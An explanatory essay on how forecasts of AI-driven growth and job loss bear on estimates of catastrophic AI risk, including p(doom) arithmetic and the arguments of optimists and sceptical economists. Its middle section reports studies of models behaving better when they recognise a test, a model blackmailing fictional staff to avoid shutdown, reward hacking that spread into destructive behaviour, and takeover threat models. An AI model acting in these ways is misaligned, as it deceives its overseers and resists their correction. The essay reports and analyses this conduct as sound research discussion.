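# How beliefs about AI's effects on growth and jobs shape estimates of catastrophic risk

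## What p(doom) measures and how growth beliefs enter it

P(doom) is a person's best guess at the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Researchers had shared such estimates for years before a mass audience noticed in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon attacked the leading AI labs when resigning from one of them, Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon's warning. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

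People who give p(doom) estimates usually also have views about the economy. Some expect AI to make output grow many times faster than it ever has. That may make them hopeful, because a rich world can pay for safety, or fearful, because an AI that can do everyone's job may not need people. Others expect barely measurable gains and worry less as a result. Still others expect mass job loss whatever happens to output. Getting from any of these beliefs to a probability of catastrophe takes further assumptions, which people seldom state.

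### What counts as doom, and by when

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several well-known estimates. Hubinger's is over 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given 10–20% for extinction, with no date attached in the article. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher but may not reflect greater worry, because it seems to cover more outcomes. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, might well count as going really badly without being extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use doom to mean literal extinction, while others include civilisation's collapse or a loss of control over society. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and OpenAI board member, expects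 permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, and says more tentatively that most people "could" die in that event.

Dates matter just as much. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner note that p(doom) figures typically refer to extinction within this century. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% within ten years and the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before) stays constant, the hazard is about 1% a year and the total risk by 2100 is roughly 54%. On the same assumption, a 10% risk by 2100 implies only a 1.4% risk in the coming decade. Few people think the hazard is really constant, but the arithmetic gives an idea of how widely the risk behind the same percentage can vary when the deadline is unstated.

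Surveys show this more clearly, because the same group answers several questions. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger describes a 2022 tournament in which experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and a 20% chance of a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%, a 250-fold gap. Karger's team then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI halving the population. The sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

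Estimates of AI risk depend on how severe an outcome forecasters are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then was 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress.

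Even an estimate with a precise outcome and a firm deadline doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes splitting an estimate into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. One expert who says 25% might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Another might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and 99.6% ignorant, which also gives odds of one to three. The second expert should revise the estimate substantially on the first good evidence, which could well be economic.

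### What normal growth looks like

The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Growth here means the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of goods and services, after inflation. The Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects growth of 2.2% for 2026 and 1.8% a year after that. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. Because quarterly growth varies far more than the long-run average, one strong quarter is very little evidence of a change in the trend.

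Small differences in the rate compound into enormous ones. The time output takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate:

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2 times as large |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 28 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 9,700 times as large |

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year for the whole world, which is the threshold in the bottom row. Other researchers use lower thresholds, so the threshold needs stating each time. "Transformative AI" is a looser term for AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by replacing human labour in most tasks.

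Two measures of productivity also come up often, and one can rise without the other. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with an example about digging trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same mile with an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal because the excavator costs as much as he saves on wages. Carlos also has two workers and the same excavator, but they dig a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is higher.

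A firm that buys many AI servers and lets staff go may resemble either Bob or Carlos, and the labour figure alone isn't enough to tell which. High labour productivity also doesn't guarantee a boom. If AI removed half of all working hours and output stayed the same, labour productivity would double while GDP growth was zero. A person can therefore forecast mass job loss without forecasting explosive growth, or the reverse.

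### How the same forecast can push two people apart

Let "growth" stand for transformative growth by some agreed date. Probability theory then requires that

P(doom) = P(growth) × P(doom | growth) + P(no growth) × P(doom | no growth)

where the upright bar means "given". All this does is divide the future into worlds with transformative growth and worlds without it, and weigh the danger in each by how likely that kind of world is. It is true by definition and contains no theory of AI.

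Ruth and Karl, two hypothetical people, both think transformative growth from AI is 20% likely, then raise their estimates to 50% after reading the same persuasive forecast. Ruth thinks an economy transformed by AI would be dangerous. Karl thinks transformative growth would mean people had learned to make AI reliable, and he fears worlds where AI is powerful but unreliable and has little legitimate use.

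| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) given growth | 30% | 2% |
| P(doom) given no growth | 5% | 12% |
| P(doom) when P(growth) is 20% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) when P(growth) is 50% | 17.5% | 7% |

Ruth and Karl start with the same p(doom) and learn the same thing, but end up with different estimates. If each person's two conditional probabilities stay fixed, the change in p(doom) equals the change in P(growth) multiplied by the difference between them. That is 30 points times 25% for Ruth and 30 points times minus 10% for Karl. Growth forecasts would not affect the p(doom) of someone who saw equal danger with and without the growth.

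News about growth may also shift the conditional probabilities. Ten years of fast, uneventful growth would probably make even Ruth think a booming economy less deadly than she had supposed. Timing matters too, because a world in which AI kills everyone before output has had time to rise belongs in the "no growth" term. Somebody who fears a sudden takeover by a system still inside a laboratory can therefore have a high p(doom) and not be reassured by 2% growth.

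Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, tie growth and doom together much more tightly. Their model is a tree of four questions. Does transformative AI arrive (probability p₁), which for them means AI that beats humans at every economically valuable task? Does it then take over the important decisions (p₂)? Are its goals misaligned with human flourishing (p₃)? If they start out well aligned, does it resist correction when circumstances change (p₄)? Then

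p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Without transformative AI, there is neither AI risk nor a great acceleration in growth. If transformative AI arrives but there is no takeover, growth rises and humanity remains safe. They argue that a true growth explosion requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit how fast the economy could grow. Every path to explosive growth in their tree therefore carries AI risk.

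That conclusion depends on how they drew the tree. As they acknowledge, it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, both of which could kill a great many people with humans still in charge. But the tree does show how little a single p(doom) figure reveals about growth. In an illustrative scenario they call "Machines of Loving Grace", takeover has a 30% chance and ends badly 65% of the time, so p(doom) is about 20%. In "Grok Will Know Better", takeover has an 80% chance and ends badly 19% of the time, so p(doom) is about 15%. Although these figures are close, the chance of a takeover that goes well and brings abundance is about 10% in the first scenario and about 65% in the second.

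### Four routes from growth to risk

One possible explanation for the gap between Ruth's two conditional probabilities is AI capability. Weak AI seems unlikely to produce 30% growth, so anyone who expects such growth must also expect systems able to do most of what people do, perhaps including what a takeover would require. A low growth forecast is a much poorer guide to how capable the forecaster expects AI to become, because they may expect either weak AI or slow diffusion, meaning that the technology spreads slowly into actual use. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists about AI progress and growth separately. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the "moderate" scenario, AI automates almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days.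 Yet the median forecast for annual US growth was only 2.5%. The researchers found that disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress.

Karl reasons from control instead. Businesses pay for work that comes out as they asked, so in an economy running on AI labour, AI would mostly do as it is told. Growiec and Prettner cite research finding two camps among AI experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and has a low p(doom), and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and has a high one. For the tool camp, each year of useful work is more evidence that AI is controllable. That evidence is strong if an uncontrollable AI would botch its work or rebel early. But Growiec and Prettner expect training on human feedback to produce agents that do whatever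 earns reward, and such agents would do excellent work until they no longer needed to. On that view, safe and unsafe systems are about equally likely to do good work, so good work hardly helps to tell them apart.

Growth might also change the danger itself. Profits from AI can pay for safety research, and richer governments can afford more oversight. But the same profits give every company a reason to race its rivals. A developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Growiec and Prettner describe firms that would prefer to keep humans in charge of decisions but can't, because they have to compete with rivals that don't. Speed matters separately from wealth. Both the optimists and the pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed in their written reasons that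 faster AI progress raises risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. A person can accept that and still think wealth lowers risk, provided it arrives slowly enough.

Sometimes the link is only a matter of definition. If "doom" includes permanent mass unemployment, then anyone who expects AI to replace most workers already has a high p(doom), even without any view on rogue machines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the MIT page, contains a result that could be mistaken for an estimate of existential catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, and inequality and unemployment was one of five that they gave more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030, even with sensible precautions. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad recession costs more than $100 billion.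 Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. In this scenario, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover. If the loss is permanent, it meets the definition of existential catastrophe used here, but unemployment that a society can recover from does not, however much misery it causes.

### Evidence, causes and choices

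Whether changing growth would change the risk depends on whether growth is a sign of risk or a cause of it. If powerful AI drives both growth and danger, a government that taxed AI services until growth fell back to 2% might leave the dangerous systems just as capable as before. Similarly, a campaign to get hospitals and small firms using the AI they can already buy would raise growth without making the most advanced systems more capable. But if growth funds a race between AI developers, cutting profits would reduce the danger. The conditional probability P(doom | growth) combines these possibilities. Ruth's 30% is her estimate of the risk if she learned that growth had taken off. To decide whether to encourage growth, a government would instead need an estimate of the risk if somebody made growth take off.

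How large a risk is and whether to accept it are separate questions. Growiec and Prettner ask what level of p(doom) a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, without predicting p(doom) itself. The answer depends on how much people value extra wealth and how they weigh future generations, neither of which is a fact about AI. Karl could put p(doom) at 7% and want AI development stopped, while Ruth could put it at 17.5% and want to continue because she thinks the boom would cure diseases that will otherwise kill people she loves.

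## The case for optimism: abundance and the means to pay for safety

Many of the people with the highest hopes for AI build it or invest in it, and three of them have explained those hopes at length. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whom Shin (2023) credits with the first widely used web browser, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei runs its rival Anthropic. All three expect AI to make people much richer and healthier, but they differ over the danger. Andreessen thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill everyone is confused, while Amodei treats it as a real risk.

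### How large the gains could be

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) credits human intelligence with lifting people out of subsistence farming. He reasons that if AI adds to everybody's intelligence, it should improve whatever intelligence improves. Every scientist, doctor and political leader would have an AI assistant. Productivity would grow much faster, bringing new industries, more jobs and higher wages, and people could take on challenges as large as curing all diseases. He gives no growth rate or dates, so the economic claim is hard to check.

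In a January 2026 interview, *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, Andreessen (2026) added that AI and robots are arriving just as population growth declines, so the remaining workers will be "at a premium". In June, he argued in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) that the largest effects are still to come and that many of the biggest obstacles are regulation, policy and infrastructure rather than technology.

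Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is much more specific. He imagines AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says such a workforce would still face limits. For example, cells grow only so fast, and people are slow to change their laws and habits. Even with those limits, he thinks AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

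Amodei starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent limits the pace of discovery. Many also could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Millions of excellent virtual biologists might therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could go a hundred times as fast, because some experiments must wait for the results of others.

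From this, Amodei predicts prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The weakest part of his argument is probably the step from discovery to treatment. He answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that large effects show up quickly, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. This answer is weaker for ageing, where the effect takes decades to appear. He accepts that researchers would need reliable biological markers of ageing to move fast, and that nobody may know within the decade whether lifespans have doubled.

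Amodei is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder for clever advisers to fix. His "dream scenario" is for developing countries to grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% in the late twentieth century. He says 20% would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in five to ten years. If population stayed constant, output per person would reach about $12,400 after ten years at that rate, roughly China's level, but only about $5,000 after five.

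In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. He refers back to his earlier essay but no longer limits the figure to poor countries. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in about four years, though that rate is still below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. Amodei also expects AI to displace many entry-level office workers.

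Altman's short essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) relies more on feedback loops. He argues that AI speeds up AI research, and that robots build more robots, along with the chip factories and data centres that AI runs on. As data centre construction is automated, the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of electricity. Altman expects both intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. Like Andreessen, he offers no growth rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was presenting a good outcome as the natural one when the default is a bad one. Altman still seems confident. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence.

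AI could improve the world without making it safer, but optimists can point to three ways the gains might lower p(doom).

### Would plenty make people less likely to fight?

People fight over land, oil and water, so abundance might give them less to fight about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing to build advanced AI, but accepts that growth could ease tensions between countries, encourage them to liberalise and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. AI could also help to monitor arms control agreements and correct the misjudgements that start wars. Andreessen goes further and predicts far fewer deaths in wartime, because leaders with AI advisers would make fewer terrible decisions under pressure. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, objects that countries at war often want to kill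 a lot of people, and that better advice could help them do it.

Growth also can't produce more of everything. A country ten times as rich still has only one head of government. Military power is relative too. Suppose two rivals start with economies of equal size, and AI makes one grow by 20% a year and the other by 5%. After five years both are richer than ever, but the first economy is about twice as large as the second. The slower country might well see that as a reason to act before the gap widens. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war.

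AI may make such shifts harder to judge, because even experts struggle to measure what an AI system can do, whereas planes and missiles are fairly easy to count. Two countries could therefore each believe they would win. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines. Others doubt it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear alone could make a government quicker to strike in a crisis.

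Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy as he thinks it will favour health, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He expects healthier and better-educated people to be more inclined towards democracy, but he doesn't rely on abundance to bring peace. His plan is for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that support it. That requires winning the kind of contest that Rendall and colleagues want governments to avoid.

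The abundance argument seems strongest for conflicts over food, water and other things that growth can supply. Ending those conflicts would save many lives, but a war that threatened humanity's survival would more likely come from great powers competing for dominance. Abundance would therefore probably reduce suffering more than it would reduce p(doom).

### Paying for safety

People tend to buy more protection as they get richer. A family that struggles to buy food, for example, is unlikely to spend much on smoke alarms. Economists have also modelled this tendency formally, and a richer world might likewise spend more on preventing catastrophes. Altman comes close to this argument when he says the world will be getting richer so quickly that people can seriously consider policies they could never consider before. He is talking about job losses, but the same reasoning could apply to safety.

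The money could pay for many kinds of protection. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Jason Crawford, an advocate of technological progress, wants developers to test AI models before release and monitor them afterwards. He also wants society to prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. Clara Collier, who is more worried about AI, replies that much of this protection has to be invented first, and mentions work on detecting viruses in wastewater, killing germs with ultraviolet light, and securing the machines that make DNA. Both want much the same protections, and general hostility to new technology would make those harder to develop.

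Whether wealth is enough depends on how the cost of safety changes as AI improves. An AI company might spend $1 billion on safety and $9 billion on making its systems more capable. If its budget grew tenfold but competition pushed the safety share down from 10% to 3%, it would spend $3 billion on safety and $97 billion on capability. If safety has a fixed price, as a network of wastewater monitors more or less does, the company's customers would be better protected than before. If the work needed to control AI grows along with its capability, they would probably be worse off, even though safety spending had tripled.

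Amodei thinks the race between AI companies will make it increasingly hard for them to concentrate on the danger of losing control. Anthropic publishes reports on each new model that often run to hundreds of pages, and he says the company could have put that effort into commercial advantage. He thinks only legislation can solve this problem.

Cheap AI could also increase how much protection people need. Today, somebody capable of making a biological weapon is likely to be a highly trained scientist with a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI could supply the skill, and that sooner or later one such person would use it to kill millions. AI would then increase both the wealth available for virus detectors and the need for them.

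Timing is another difficulty. Altman suggests solving the alignment problem first and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. On that plan, most of the new wealth arrives after the most important safety work is over. Earlier profits and earlier AI could still help, though Amodei's list of limits suggests that AI would help unevenly. Alignment research happens largely on computers, so extra intelligence can speed it up a great deal, but passing laws and negotiating treaties require persuading people, who may not move much faster even if the drafting improves.

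### Will buyers insist on AI they can control?

Karl, the hypothetical optimist, expected AI to stay controllable because businesses pay only for work done as they asked. Developers would therefore have to learn to control AI in order to sell it.

Customers would also help find the faults. Amodei explains that AI's weaknesses rarely last because developers measure what each model does badly, customers report further problems, and developers train the next model on the tasks that went wrong. Image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed they always would. Developers often fix such faults within a few months. If disobedience is a fault of this kind, commercial pressure should get rid of it too.

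Customers can easily spot an extra finger, but they may never see the conditions under which an AI system would disobey. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, recognised some safety tests as tests. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer represented the situation as a test, and its behaviour got worse. This single experiment doesn't establish that the model would have done anything catastrophic, but it suggests that a system can behave better under observation than it would elsewhere.

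Even a long record of good behaviour doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI system completes a million bookkeeping jobs without disobeying once. Its failure rate on similar jobs is then very likely below about three in a million. But that record is much weaker evidence about what the system would do if it ran a country's computer networks and could stop anyone from switching it off, because none of the jobs gave it that opportunity. Customers also couldn't respond to a successful takeover by switching to another supplier.

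Even when buyers can see what they are getting, they may want something that is bad for other people. Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Advertisers pay for those feeds, which work very well for them. Buyers also can't choose a safer product if every developer's systems fail in similar ways, which Amodei thinks is possible because companies use similar training methods.

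Andreessen doesn't need the argument about buyers. He thinks AI will stay under control because it is code that people own and operate. He argues that it isn't alive, so it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. Safety depends on which actions a system takes, whether or not it has desires. Andreessen also complains that people who fear AI never say what evidence would prove them wrong.

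Researchers have also run more tests since Andreessen wrote in 2023. In one that Amodei describes, researchers told Claude that it was going to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other leading developers often did the same. Critics call such scenarios artificial. Amodei replies that real training might contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that in real training environments, a model that had cheated on its tasks went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved that problem by changing the model's instructions, which gives the optimists some support. But finding the problem took a deliberate investigation, and customers' complaints might not have revealed it.

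Commercial success is therefore good evidence that developers can make AI reliable at the work people pay for. This evidence should lower p(doom) somewhat for people who expected AI to be too erratic for that work, but hardly at all for people who already expected dangerous systems to work well.

### How high hopes and a high p(doom) fit together

Amodei thinks growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, and he has also given a 25% chance of things going really badly, without specifying a precise outcome or date. These views are consistent because most of the benefit and most of the danger come from the same event, the arrival of very powerful AI. He writes that an AI workforce that can do a century of biology in a decade would also have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

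Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving and that all of Amodei's 25% depends on it. There is a 65% chance that powerful AI arrives and things don't go really badly, and a 10% chance that it never arrives. The risk given its arrival is 25 divided by 90, or about 28%. If a breakthrough made powerful AI certain to arrive and changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would rise from 25% to about 28%, and the chance of powerful AI without disaster would rise from 65% to about 72%. Someone with these estimates would become both more hopeful and more afraid after the breakthrough.

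*Machines of Loving Grace* is also explicitly about what could happen if everything goes right. It can convince a reader that success would be better than they had thought without changing how likely they think success is. Amodei says he usually talks more about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks.

Amodei believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, but he bases this on better training, methods for inspecting what happens inside AI models, monitoring, and law, rather than on wealth. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the money a trap because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes it very hard for governments to impose even simple restraints. His forecast of rapid growth is therefore poor support for the idea that growth will make AI safer. Andreessen can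 treat large gains as almost entirely good news because he rules out AI acting against its owners. Amodei doesn't rule it out, so for him a larger boom means more capable systems to control and a stronger financial incentive not to slow down.

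## The case for calm: modest gains and slow adoption

Many economists expect far less growth than the 10–20% a year that Amodei thinks possible. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued that AI would be useful for only a small part of the economy's work within ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI may become able to do much more, but that organisations will take decades to make full use of it. Growth would stay low in both cases, but the danger could differ greatly between the two.

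### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small savings across an economy. If some group of tasks makes up 5% of GDP and AI makes those tasks 10% cheaper, the whole economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same labour and capital. That is a 0.5% rise in TFP. For AI, the sum has four inputs:

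TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI pays for itself × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the value produced

*AI and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, reworks Acemoglu's calculation and explains where each of his numbers comes from. A task is "exposed" if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 19.9% of the economy was exposed to language models, so Acemoglu's first input is about 20%.

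A person may still do an exposed task more cheaply than AI. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where costs are easier to model, and found that at current prices US firms would gain from using AI in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that 23% to AI in general. Multiplying it by the 20% of the economy that is exposed gives 4.6% of the economy.

Acemoglu estimates the saving on each task by averaging the results of two experiments. One found a 40% productivity gain for analysts using ChatGPT, and the other a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. AI saves on wages, but tasks also use buildings and equipment, so he multiplies the 27% average by labour's share of the value produced in exposed tasks, 53.5%. The total saving comes to about 14%, the figure he gives in an article for Fortune (2024).

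A 14% saving on 4.6% of the economy raises TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. At the usual US growth rate of 2% a year, the economy grows by 0.66% in four months.

### Why Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times larger

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, sets the two sets of inputs side by side. Starting from Acemoglu's inputs and replacing them one at a time gives the following:

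| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Exposed share raised from 20% to 60% | 2.0% | 0.20 points |
| Share where AI pays raised from 23% to 50% | 4.3% | 0.43 points |
| Labour saving raised from 27% to 40% | 6.4% | 0.64 points |
| Labour share raised from 53.5% to 57% | 6.8% | 0.68 points |

The change to the exposed share matters most, since it triples the result by itself, but it also has the weakest justification. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks workers do. Studies that count tasks get about 20%. The 60% is also a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares are similar. So the largest part of the gap comes from how to define exposure, not how fast AI will improve. With 20% and their other inputs unchanged, Aghion and Bunel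 would have got 0.23 points a year.

Their second change seems easier to defend. By using 23%, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be no cheaper in ten years than at the start. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, in which case AI would pay for itself in about half of the vision tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

To reach a 40% saving, they add an experiment in which programmers became 55.8% more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was so narrow. Treating a 40% productivity gain as a 40% saving also inflates the result a little, because someone who produces 40% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by only about 29%.

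Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to growth, depending on the inputs. They check this against earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. Their estimate leaves out any help AI gives in finding new ideas, which could raise growth permanently, and any harm from a few large companies controlling data and computing power.

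Other estimates fall in between. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.25–0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. For 2026, the Stone Center adds three scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, which it converts to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030. Even the last, which Korinek and colleagues call "extreme", would only raise ordinary growth from 2% to about 4%.

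On Acemoglu's definitions, none of the formula's inputs can exceed 100%, so the largest gain it can give is 53.5% over ten years, or about 4.4% a year, if AI did all the labour in every task at no cost. The formula is an approximation for small changes and would become unreliable long before that point. A low figure from this method therefore can't be evidence against explosive growth. People who expect explosive growth think AI will produce new ideas and more AI workers, and the formula includes neither.

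### Which of the 2024 assumptions have aged

In the Fortune article, Acemoglu wrote that helping doctors with diagnosis would take much more reliable models, not "gimmicks" like language models that can write Shakespearean sonnets. This view of language models is out of date, since they now run the coding agents that write and debug software, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In a July 2026 interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan, who is no enthusiast for rapid change, said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate that AI could usefully affect only 4.6% of tasks within a decade.

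Three of Acemoglu's four inputs are out of date. The 20% reflects what researchers in 2023 thought language models could speed up. The 27% comes from studies of people using early chatbots, before agents could do long tasks on their own. The 23% was calculated with the cost of AI held constant.

His worry about reliability has held up better. Narayanan describes tests of models that three leading companies released over roughly two years in a July 2026 lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Standard benchmarks would report the same 70% accuracy for two agents that differ in reliability. One succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, so a business can safely give it those tasks. The other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on all tasks, which makes it nearly useless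 for unsupervised work.

Acemoglu's reasons for estimating that AI will add only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth no longer hold, but the estimate could still turn out to be right. Suppose Aghion and Bunel are correct that AI is relevant to 60% of the economy and saves 40% of labour costs, but firms use it for only 5% of the exposed work instead of 50%. The gain over ten years is then 0.68%, almost exactly what Acemoglu predicted. In 2026, Korinek and colleagues still included a modest scenario in which AI reaches only a fifth of the work it could affect.

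However, the same forecast would now be much less reassuring about risk. In 2024, someone could expect low growth because AI was weak, and a weak AI can't take over the world. Someone who expects low growth now probably has to believe that AI is powerful but people are slow to use it.

### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed account of why people would be slow to adopt AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed nearly everything. They separate three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products, which can require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. Each process has its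 own speed limit, and a breakthrough in invention doesn't remove the limits on innovation or diffusion.

AI products take longer to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero practiced chess against itself and within a few hours could beat everyone. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers could expand practice on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. A sepsis detection tool made by the company Epic had a different problem. It looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but when hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases.

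Diffusion is even slower. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because their machines still stood in rows along a central shaft. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, when factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Factories also had to hire and train workers differently to make these changes.

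By July 2026, Narayanan had divided diffusion into early adoption, when people try the tools, and adaptation, when organisations rebuild themselves around them. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. Coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing it, maintaining it and answering for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, each project would take two thirds as long and an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as many. (Economists call the remaining work a bottleneck, and growth models treat it formally.)

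The case for calm does not require AI to stop improving. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to change how convincing they find the thesis because a new model disappoints or impresses them. This makes the thesis robust but hard to test in the short run. Rapid progress in laboratories is only weak evidence against it, and both they and many people who expect a later explosion in growth would predict slow growth now.

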